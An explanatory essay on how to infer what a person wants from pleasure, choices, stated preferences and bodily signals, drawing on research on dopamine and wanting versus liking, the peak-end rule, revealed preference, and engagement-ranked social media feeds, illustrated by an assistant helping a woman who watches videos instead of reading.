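Most nights the woman picks up her phone, watches videos and enjoys them less than she expected. An assistant trying to serve her could go by what she feels drawn to, what she chooses or what she enjoys. These usually agree, because people tend to be drawn to things they like. But neuroscientists have found that wanting a reward and enjoying it depend on partly different brain systems, and psychologists have found that people sometimes choose to repeat the more painful of two experiences.

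### Wanting without liking

In this research, wanting means the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it, also called incentive salience. Liking means the pleasure felt when the reward arrives. Many researchers put "wanting" in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, it need not involve a conscious goal. The everyday word covers more, so the woman wants to read in that sense even if she feels no pull when she sees the novel.

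In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed their minds. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces. Berridge and his colleagues expected rats to show less pleasure at sweetness when a drug blocked their dopamine, but the rats reacted as before. They then destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the parts of the brain most involved in reward. These rats never ate or drank on their own, yet they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

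Liking seems to depend on smaller systems. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge found a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, where an opioid drug made rats lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. The same drug in nearby areas made them eat more without any extra sign of pleasure.

| | How researchers measure wanting | How they measure liking |
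|---|---|---|
| Rats | How hard a rat works for a reward, and whether it approaches the cue | Lip-licking and gaping when a taste reaches its mouth |
| People | Ratings of craving, button presses, and how strongly a cue catches the eye | Ratings of pleasure, and facial expressions |

The results in people are similar. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward but not of how much they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. These ratings are self-reports, and a rat's face is only an outward sign of whatever it feels. Neither kind of evidence would be convincing alone, but they are more convincing together because they agree.

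### How wanting can grow

Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that some drugs make the dopamine system more reactive, a change called sensitisation. In vulnerable people, repeated use increases the dopamine released in response to the drug and to cues associated with it, and the change can last for years after they stop. Because dopamine drives wanting, they want the drug more, while the pleasure it gives them may fall or stay the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, but their liking for it stayed high and steady.

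The pull comes in bursts that depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. Robinson and Berridge think such bursts help explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, even though they sincerely want to stay off the drug and don't expect to enjoy it much. They don't think the theory explains all drug use. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many drug users stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

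Wanting can affect behaviour without the person noticing. The psychologist Marian Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On some days, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons gave only salt water, and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

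Medicines for Parkinson's disease give further evidence. Up to 45 percent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients take much more L-dopa, another dopamine medicine, than their doctors prescribed, and visit several neurologists to get it. They want it more than other patients do without necessarily liking it more.

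Some other researchers think people keep taking drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal, and others think drug use becomes an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse when they aren't in distress, and that someone who has to find money and a dealer every day is solving new problems rather than repeating a routine. Some researchers also doubt that opioid addiction depends on dopamine in the same way as addiction to stimulants. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the theory does cover opioids, but accept that this is controversial. They are defending their own theory in both papers. The evidence that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking is stronger than the evidence that sensitisation is the main cause of addiction.

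Most people who watch too many videos are not addicts, and the woman may just be tired. But rats are more strongly attracted to a cue that brings food half the time than to one that always brings it, and a stream of videos in which a few are very good and most are dull might attract her in a similar way. The rat experiments don't show whether it does.

### Rats that returned to a painful rod

An animal can even be drawn to something that only hurts it. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) put rats in a chamber with an electrified metal rod. They had used a virus to make neurons in each rat's central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to light. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated those neurons through an optical fibre.

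Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod a few times, tried to bury it and then kept away. Over three days they averaged 1.75 shocks a session. Rats with light-sensitive neurons averaged about 14, whether the light activated all types of neuron or only those with D1 dopamine receptors. In a separate test, both groups with light-sensitive neurons climbed over a barrier and touched the rod again, on average ten or more times in 20 minutes. They also sought out a sound and a smell that they had learned to associate with the rod.

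The results don't fit well with the idea that the light numbed the pain. The rats still flinched, and when the researchers switched the laser off on the fourth day, the average fell to two or three shocks, then rose to about 11 when they switched it on again. The results also don't fit well with the idea that the rats put up with the shocks because the light itself was rewarding. Some of the rats never worked for the light when they could get it without shocks, yet they were still strongly attracted to the rod. Any rat could have had the light without the pain by sitting next to the rod and not touching it, but none did. A harmless rod that triggered the laser attracted these rats no more than it attracted the controls.

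Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have wanted the rod, as an attractive object, rather than the shocks. In an earlier paper, *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020), Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge used the same method with ordinary rewards. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

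If we inferred preferences from choices alone, we would conclude that these rats preferred the rod to the safe end of the chamber. That would describe their behaviour correctly but would be a poor reason to give them more rods. We can't tell from the experiment how often people want things they don't enjoy at all. Robinson and Berridge think this may happen in a few extreme cases of addiction.

### Adding up an experience

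Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham did in 1789. Later they used it for whatever people's choices seem to maximise. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) argues that both ideas are useful and that economists should measure them separately.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | The weight an outcome has in a person's choices | Videos usually win when the woman chooses |
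| Experienced utility | How good or bad an outcome feels while she lives through it | She is mildly bored for most of the evening |
| Remembered utility | How good or bad she later judges it to have been | She recalls one very funny clip |
| Predicted utility | How good or bad she expects it to be | She thinks one more video will relax her |

They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock every time he uses it, but he forgets by the next morning. He is as likely to use one as the other, so the toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though one hurts him.

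To measure experienced utility, Kahneman and his co-authors start with how a person feels at each moment. If she rates her feelings at equal intervals, with zero for neither good nor bad, the total for the whole episode is

total utility = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

where each u is one rating. With continuous ratings, the total is the area between the curve and the zero line. This gives duration its full weight. If ten minutes of the evening rate +6 and two hours rate −1, the total is 10 × 6 − 120 × 1, or −60, however fondly she remembers the ten minutes.

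This rule follows from three assumptions. Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the total. Making one moment feel better never makes the whole worse. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Under these assumptions, the ratings may still need converting before we add them, because a pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as a pain rated 4. We can add the raw numbers only if equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling.

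People don't seem to judge past experiences by adding them up. According to the peak-end rule, they come close to averaging the most intense moment and the last one. Here are two painful episodes, with one rating a minute:

| | Short episode | Long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pain ratings | 8, 8 | 8, 8, 5 |
| Total | 16 | 21 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 |
| Average of all ratings | 8 | 7 |

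The long episode contains all the pain of the short one plus another minute, so it is worse however we convert the ratings into amounts of pain, as long as a 5 counts as some pain. But someone whose memory follows the peak-end rule will remember the long episode as less bad and choose to repeat it over the short one.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students go through two painful trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt but usually less. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. So did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment, in which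 nobody rated the pain as it happened.

Students were more likely to choose the long trial if its ending had felt better. Seventeen of the 21 students whose pain had dropped by at least two points on a 0-to-14 scale chose it, compared with five of the other 11. Most knew which trial had lasted longer. One student, after comparing the times, muttered that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense". The researchers call choosing the long trial a mistake because they don't believe anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. When people in other experiments compared written pain ratings for a short and a long episode side by side, they nearly always chose the short one.

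Doctors found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. In an early study, patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the peak pain and the pain at the end, but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

The researchers then ran a trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, 2003). For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for about a minute after they had finished. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what had come before. Patients ranked the procedure among eight unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst. The average rank was 4.1 for the longer version and 4.6 for the usual one. Over a typical follow-up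 of five years, about half of patients came back for another colonoscopy. The odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer version, which corresponds to roughly 55 percent of patients instead of 46. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038).

Later research supports the neglect of duration better than it supports a special role for peaks and endings. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that the peak-end average correlated 0.58 with people's later judgements. The plain average of all the moments correlated about as strongly, and duration had almost no effect. In the worked example, the plain average also favours the long episode, by 7 to 8. So the students who held their hands in cold water could have been using either rule.

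Other things affect memory too. In 2008 Simon Kemp and colleagues collected daily happiness ratings from people on holiday and found that happiness on their most memorable or unusual day predicted their later judgement of the holiday better than the peak and the end did. *Recalling pain experienced during a colonoscopy* (Gavaruzzi, Lotto and Rumiati, 2010) found that patients' recall of pain depended on how much the pain had varied and how much they had expected. If the woman tells her assistant on Sunday that Tuesday evening was lovely, she may be accurately reporting a memory based on only ten good minutes.

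### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

The students who chose the long trial were probably trying to avoid pain, and their memories misled them. People may also choose something knowing that it won't make them happiest. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave imaginary choices to 2,699 people, including a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job that paid $140,000 and left time for six. Most people said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

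The option people said they would choose was the one they thought would make them happier 83 percent of the time, and almost always when the choice was between an apple and an orange. Expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else the researchers measured. But when the two answers differed, they usually differed in the same direction, which careless answering would not explain. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12 percent thought more sleep would make them happier but said they would choose more money, while only 1 percent said the reverse. Among students who expected a difference in happiness between following a passion and a more practical career, 35 percent thought the passion would make them happier but said they would choose the practical career, while only 3 percent said the reverse.

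The researchers asked students how each option would affect other parts of life. Beyond students' own happiness, the effects that helped most to explain their choices were those on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status. But in a choice between a concert and a duty, 12 percent of the Denver patients would go to the concert even though they thought doing their duty would be better for their own well-being, while only 7 percent would do their duty even though they thought the concert would be better for them.

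These results may mean that people care about things other than happiness and knowingly trade some of it away, or that they are choosing badly. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people who are trying to be sensible give too much weight to things they can count, such as a salary, and too little to how they expect to feel. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because someone who has thought hard about money and someone dazzled by it would give the same answers. The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents were only predicting their happiness.

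People often predict poorly what they will enjoy. In two experiments that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe, people could not predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change over a week of eating or hearing it repeatedly. Someone might turn down a better-paid job because she expects to be less happy in it, when she would have been just as happy.

### Should pleasure decide?

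Pleasure is an obvious candidate for the standard, because it is the part of an outcome that the person herself feels and it can expose mistakes that choices hide. The man keeps using the painful toaster, but that doesn't show it is good for him. Pleasure also matters in people who can no longer make a considered judgement about what they value. Margo, the woman with Alzheimer's disease, could enjoy a sandwich even if she could no longer say what made her life good. And if sensitisation has made a person want something more, but she neither enjoys it nor approves of wanting it, the wanting seems a weak reason to give her more of it.

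But people value many things for reasons other than how they feel. In 2004 Kahneman and colleagues published a survey of 909 working women in Texas, who rated looking after their children as less enjoyable than watching television. Few parents would conclude that they should watch more television. A man who sits with his dying father may have a miserable month and still be sure he was right to do it. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter in the end, can reply that the man would have felt guilty for years if he had stayed away. But he would probably still go even if a pill could remove the guilt, because he is there for his father's sake.

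The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and nearly half said they would stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they dislike giving up the life they have. But about half would leave, and a hedonist has to explain why they would risk a less pleasant life to have a real one.

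Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin apply their method only where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility the relevant standard. That judgement is easy for a choice between two toasters or two ways of doing the same operation, but harder for a choice of career. Kahneman later changed his mind about how widely the standard applies. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, he gave up on happiness, and in interviews in 2018 he said that people mostly want to be satisfied with their lives, which is a different goal. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues gives this some support, since people's choices matched their expected life satisfaction more closely than their expected happiness.

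Adding up moments may also leave out something about the whole life. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that a life that starts badly and improves can be better than one that starts well and declines, even if their moments add up to the same total. Kahneman and his co-authors can include the pride or regret a person feels along the way, because those feelings affect her ratings at the time. But if the order matters in itself, their third assumption fails. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with treating the parts of an experience as separable and their timing as irrelevant. *Back to Kahneman* raises the more practical difficulty that researchers may struggle to find episodes whose value doesn't depend on what else happens in the person's life. The value of a dull hour of piano practice, for example, may depend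 on a concert two years later.

Someone who thinks pleasure should count would still need to measure it, usually by asking people. A rating given during a video is a self-report, so this approach still relies on what people say. But rating the video while watching it avoids two common sources of error, because the woman doesn't have to remember how she felt or explain why. Outsiders can partly check such ratings, though mild boredom is harder to see than pain. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute, and the peak and end of these estimates correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. The woman might also use the scale differently from one week to the next, or say she is enjoying herself because she thinks she ought to be.

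An assistant could give pleasure the most weight when a person is looking for pleasure. If she asks for something relaxing, a week of enjoyment ratings taken while she reads and watches things would be more useful than a list of what she clicked on. If she is reading for an exam, or because on reflection she values being a reader, low ratings might be a reason to suggest a better book or a shorter session, but they wouldn't show that she should stop reading.

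The colonoscopy trial raises a harder case. Leaving the instrument in for an extra minute causes the patient more pain that day, but gives him a better memory of the procedure and makes him somewhat more likely to come back for a test that could catch cancer early. The extra minute might therefore reduce his total pain over his lifetime. The doctors in the trial didn't tell patients about the added time, but an ordinary clinic could explain it beforehand and let each patient decide.

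## What does behaviour show about what a person wants?

Suppose the assistant's records show that the woman watched videos on 26 of the last 30 evenings. Unlike her own account, the records don't depend on her memory or on how she would like to appear. But they show only what she did, so the assistant has to work out what she wanted.

### From a choice to a preference

To conclude that she prefers videos to reading, the assistant has to assume that she noticed both options and had true beliefs about them, as with any inference from choices. If each video started automatically, she may not have thought about reading after the first one. The assistant also has to assume that she was free to choose. If her reading lamp was broken, she couldn't have chosen to read.

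A person's choice shows only what they prefer among the options they really had. A man who takes a dangerous job because nothing else will pay the rent has shown that he prefers the job to eviction, but he may still care a great deal about his safety.

Economists can check whether someone's choices are circular, in which case no single ranking explains them. But consistent choices can also be mistaken. Someone who believes a useless tea cures headaches may buy it instead of aspirin every week.

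### One act, several goals

Even a perfectly regular habit fits more than one explanation, because a person's behaviour depends both on her goals and on how well she pursues them. Each row of this table predicts that the woman will watch videos tonight:

| Value of videos to her | Value of reading to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | She picks whatever is worth more to her |
| 1 | 2 | She picks whatever is closest, which is the phone |
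| 0 | 0 | She repeats what she did yesterday |
| 1 | 2 | She always picks whatever is worth less to her |

The assistant could test the second explanation by asking her to leave the phone in the kitchen. If she fetches it, she isn't just picking whatever is closest. But a stubborn observer could say that she still values reading more and is making some other error, such as fetching the phone out of habit.

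*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any goal can fit any behaviour if we make no assumptions about how the person turns goals into actions. This is true even if we know what she would do in every situation. The paper also argues that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations like the last one in the table are about as simple as sensible ones.

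People still often guess one another's goals correctly because they share assumptions, for example that people usually pursue what they like but get tired and distracted. Asking the woman what she wants doesn't remove the need for assumptions, since her answer is also behaviour. "I'd rather read" is evidence of what she wants only if we assume that people's words usually have something to do with what they want.

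### When choices are likely to mislead

Economists often treat people's choices as a guide to their real interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five circumstances in which this is risky, based mostly on evidence about savings.

| Circumstance | Evidence about money | The woman's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a default | At four companies, 25 to 43 percent of new employees joined the savings plan within six months if they had to sign up, and 86 to 96 percent if they had to opt out | The next video starts by itself |
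| Complicated options | For every ten extra funds on offer, participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower | Choosing a new novel takes effort |
| Little experience | New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones | She hasn't read for a whole evening in months |
| Marketing | Some investors pay many times more than others for funds that track the same index | Video makers choose images that attract clicks |
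| Costs now, benefits later | Many employees plan to save more and then don't | Reading takes effort at first and is satisfying later |

The last circumstance can make someone contradict herself even when she has no false beliefs. In a model that Beshears and colleagues use, a person gives only half weight to anything that isn't happening now. Suppose starting the novel on Tuesday takes the woman 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of satisfaction on Wednesday. On Monday, both the effort and the satisfaction are in the future, so reading is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1, and she plans to read. On Tuesday evening, the effort is immediate, so reading is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she picks up the phone.

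Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more from what people do. Researchers can give more weight to the choices of experienced people, or remove the default and require everyone to choose. When one company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its savings plan, enrolment was higher than when employees had to opt in and lower than when they were enrolled automatically.

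Beshears and colleagues also think economists should listen to what people say about their own choices. At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of that group said they would increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as empty talk. Beshears and colleagues reply that a good theory should explain both the plan and the failure to carry it out. When different kinds of evidence about people's interests conflict, they think governments should let people decide for themselves.

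### Setting mistakes aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare by people's choices even when those choices conflict. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, however and whenever the choice is offered. If the woman always takes crime novels over historical ones, the rule counts crime novels as better for her. But if on Sunday she chooses reading for Tuesday evening, and on Tuesday she chooses videos, the rule doesn't rank either above the other.

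Some people would trust her Sunday choice because she made it away from temptation. Others would trust her Tuesday choice because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which choice should count would not settle this. She would have to answer in advance, so her answer could be biased in the same way as her Sunday choice.

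But they would ignore choices in which a person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American in London who looks left, sees no cars and steps into the road. He knows that traffic comes from the right but isn't thinking about that. Nobody would conclude that he wants to be hit by a bus. In their view, he misunderstood his options but chose sensibly given what he believed. To identify such cases, researchers could test what people know, ask whether they overlooked something, or use evidence about the brain.

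This rule would keep the evenings when the woman thought about the novel and picked up the phone anyway, but exclude those when she didn't notice that another video had begun.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a family of such proposals. They think economists who try to remove errors from people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

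One of their examples is an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would sell it for. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers' value is too high or the choosers' is too low.

They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has an ordinary man's tastes but perfect knowledge, memory and self-control. The ordinary man is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. The same might be true of SuperReasoner, since seeing the cake could make him want it without causing any error in his reasoning.

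Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, which can be judged by a standard outside the buyer's mind. Their objection is strongest against economists who assume that everyone has one true price for a mug. Bernheim and Rangel don't need that assumption, because they can leave the conflict between the two prices unresolved. But they still have to decide when someone has misunderstood her options, which can be difficult. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, office workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. Hunger might have distorted their judgement or reminded them what being hungry is like.

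Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. He bases such correction on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality), rather than on how she reasons. This could avoid the picture of a trapped reasoner. But structural rationality alone would not settle whether the students should raise one price or lower the other, since either change would make the prices agree.

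### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would do things like reply to, repost or linger on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the resulting rankings with what users said they wanted.

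806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all their tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

| What the researchers measured | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets, in standard deviations |
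|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How much users wanted such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so their past behaviour showed something about what they wanted. But they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so spending more time there didn't mean that users wanted everything the algorithm showed them.

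Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets, about 20 per user, by how much the user had said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side.

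The researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, so they could not tell whether users would have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents. Users may also have hesitated to tell researchers that they enjoy angry tweets. The study therefore shows that a feed based on what users click can differ from one based on what they say they want, but not that the second is better for them.

Different kinds of behaviour can also suggest different values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring, and measured the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. Posts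 that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, while posts they replied to hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more to argue with. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. But replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, and the researchers have not tested whether arguing causes the mismatch.

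### Longer sessions, less benefit

A company that only wanted to make its users happy could still go wrong by trying to keep them watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

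In their model, a person has a forward-looking system, which weighs up whether to continue, and an impulsive one, which reacts to the latest item. Each video is worth v on average to the forward-looking system, as long as it still wants more. The time it takes is worth W, because she could have spent it on something else. After each video, the chance that she still wants more is q. The chance that a video triggers the impulse to watch another, whether or not she wants more, is p. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. Her expected net benefit from a session is

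(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part is what she gains from the videos she wants, and the second is what she loses on the extra ones. The expected number of videos is 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. If the videos become more moreish, this happens:

| Chance of an impulse to continue (p) | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Net benefit |
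|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | −4, so she stays away |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, her sessions grow from five videos to nine while her benefit falls from 5 to 1. If she had watched nine videos because she wanted nine, her benefit would have been 9. The company would see the same average session in both cases. If it made the videos slightly more moreish, her sessions would get longer until she suddenly quit, and the company might not understand why.

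Videos that make her want to keep watching aren't always worse for her, because they may also be more worth watching. Kleinberg and colleagues also simplify by assuming that she can estimate the benefit of a session before she starts. They treat the forward-looking system's preferences as her real ones, too. Infante and colleagues would ask what justifies that, and the model can't justify it because it is one of the model's assumptions.

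They recommend that companies survey users as well as track their behaviour. A company could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. It could also check whether changes that lengthen sessions make people more or less satisfied. A small number of answers could show whether the much larger record of behaviour is a good guide to what users want.

### Choices without words

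Animal welfare researchers can't ask their subjects anything, so they have developed ways to learn more from choices. In 1965 a British government committee advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages and recommended a heavier mesh. When Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the hexagonal wire.

A simple choice shows which option an animal prefers, but not how much it cares. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues made farmed mink push through weighted doors to reach extra compartments containing things such as toys, a second nest or a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers locked them out of it for a day, the mink's cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about as much as when they had no food.

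Choices also depend on experience. In the 1970s Marian Dawkins found that hens accustomed to battery cages tended at first to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run after trying it. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod show that an animal can work hard for a reward that isn't good for it.

Babies can also work for what they want. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported that newborns changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother instead of another woman. In the 1920s and 1930s the paediatrician Clara Davis let 15 newly weaned babies choose their own meals from about 30 foods. Nurses gave them a food only when they reached for it or pointed to it. The babies ate strange combinations but grew well, and one with rickets took cod-liver oil until he recovered. Davis attributed the results to the foods on offer, which were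 all simple and wholesome and so gave the babies little opportunity to choose badly.

Refusal can be harder to interpret. A man with advanced dementia who turns away from a spoon may be full, dislike the soup, have a sore tooth, find it hard to swallow or not recognise the soup as food. Some relatives may wonder whether he wants to die. Carers can narrow down the reason by changing one thing at a time, such as the food, the time of day or the person holding the spoon. If he eats ice cream, for example, he isn't refusing all food.

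Bernheim and Rangel regard the choices of young children and people with dementia as unreliable. They suggest relying instead on the choices of similar people who can decide for themselves, while taking account of how the person responds to different experiences. But people who judge on someone else's behalf can be wrong too. In 1988 Carolyn Green and colleagues offered items to people with profound disabilities and recorded which ones they approached. The results didn't match what staff thought these people liked, and the items the people approached worked better as rewards than items only the staff had favoured.

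The law sometimes gives authority to a person's refusal even when nobody can explain it. In England and Wales, researchers studying an adult who can't consent must generally stop a procedure if the adult appears to object, unless the procedure is meant to protect them from harm or reduce their pain. Whether an advance directive should override a later refusal of treatment is a separate question.

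### Testing a habit

These methods can also help people who can speak, especially when what they say differs from what they habitually do. Like the mink's doors, a short delay can show how much someone wants something at that moment. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues reported a study of 280 people who used a phone app that made them wait a few seconds before opening social media, then let them change their minds. They gave up on about 36 percent of their attempts to open it. They had chosen to use the app, so they probably already wanted to cut down.

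People can also try going without something, as Dawkins's hens tried the outdoor run. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The typical user had asked for about $100. Those who left became slightly happier on average and used Facebook less afterwards. They may have asked for that much partly because they knew little about life without it.

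The assistant could suggest that the woman charge her phone in the hall for a week and leave the novel on the sofa. If she fetches the phone every night, she is strongly drawn to it, though she may still not enjoy the videos much. If she picks up the novel and keeps reading, where she kept her phone may have had a lot to do with how she spent those 26 evenings. If she dismisses the assistant's nine o'clock reminder every night but still says she wants to read, the assistant should stop sending it, but it needn't conclude that she has given up on reading.

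## What can the body and the brain add to what a person says?

A camera could film the woman's face while she watches videos, and a wristband could measure how much she sweats. These signals change from moment to moment, even when she presses nothing, and she would find most of them hard to fake. But someone has to infer what she wants from her pupil size or a brain scan, based on what the same signal has meant in other people or on other occasions.

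### From a signal to a want

Suppose 30 percent of people want a certain product. A bodily signal appears in 80 percent of those who want it and 30 percent of those who don't. Among 100 people, that gives:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want it | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Don't want it | 21 | 49 | 70 |

Of the 45 people who show the signal, 24 want the product, or 53 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

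P(want, given signal) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.53

The signal raises the estimate from 30 to 53 percent, but a company that assumed everyone with the signal wanted the product would be wrong about nearly half of them. It could be more confident that people without the signal don't want the product, since only 6 in 55, or 11 percent, do.

Neuroscientists call reasoning from brain activity back to a mental state "reverse inference." Most experiments work in the other direction. Researchers put people in a certain state and measure how often a signal follows. To reason backwards, they also need to know how common the state is and how often the signal appears without it. Suppose 30 percent of people want something, and the signal appears in 80 percent of them. If it also appears in 80 percent of everyone else, seeing it in someone still leaves a 30 percent chance that they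 want it.

### Pupils and sweat

An eye tracker measures pupil width, and electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. To estimate someone's interest in a picture, researchers typically compare readings from just before and just after it appears. An increase usually means the person has become more alert or is making more effort, which can happen for many reasons. In the choice blindness experiments, for example, researchers disagreed about whether people's pupils widened from surprise or from effort.

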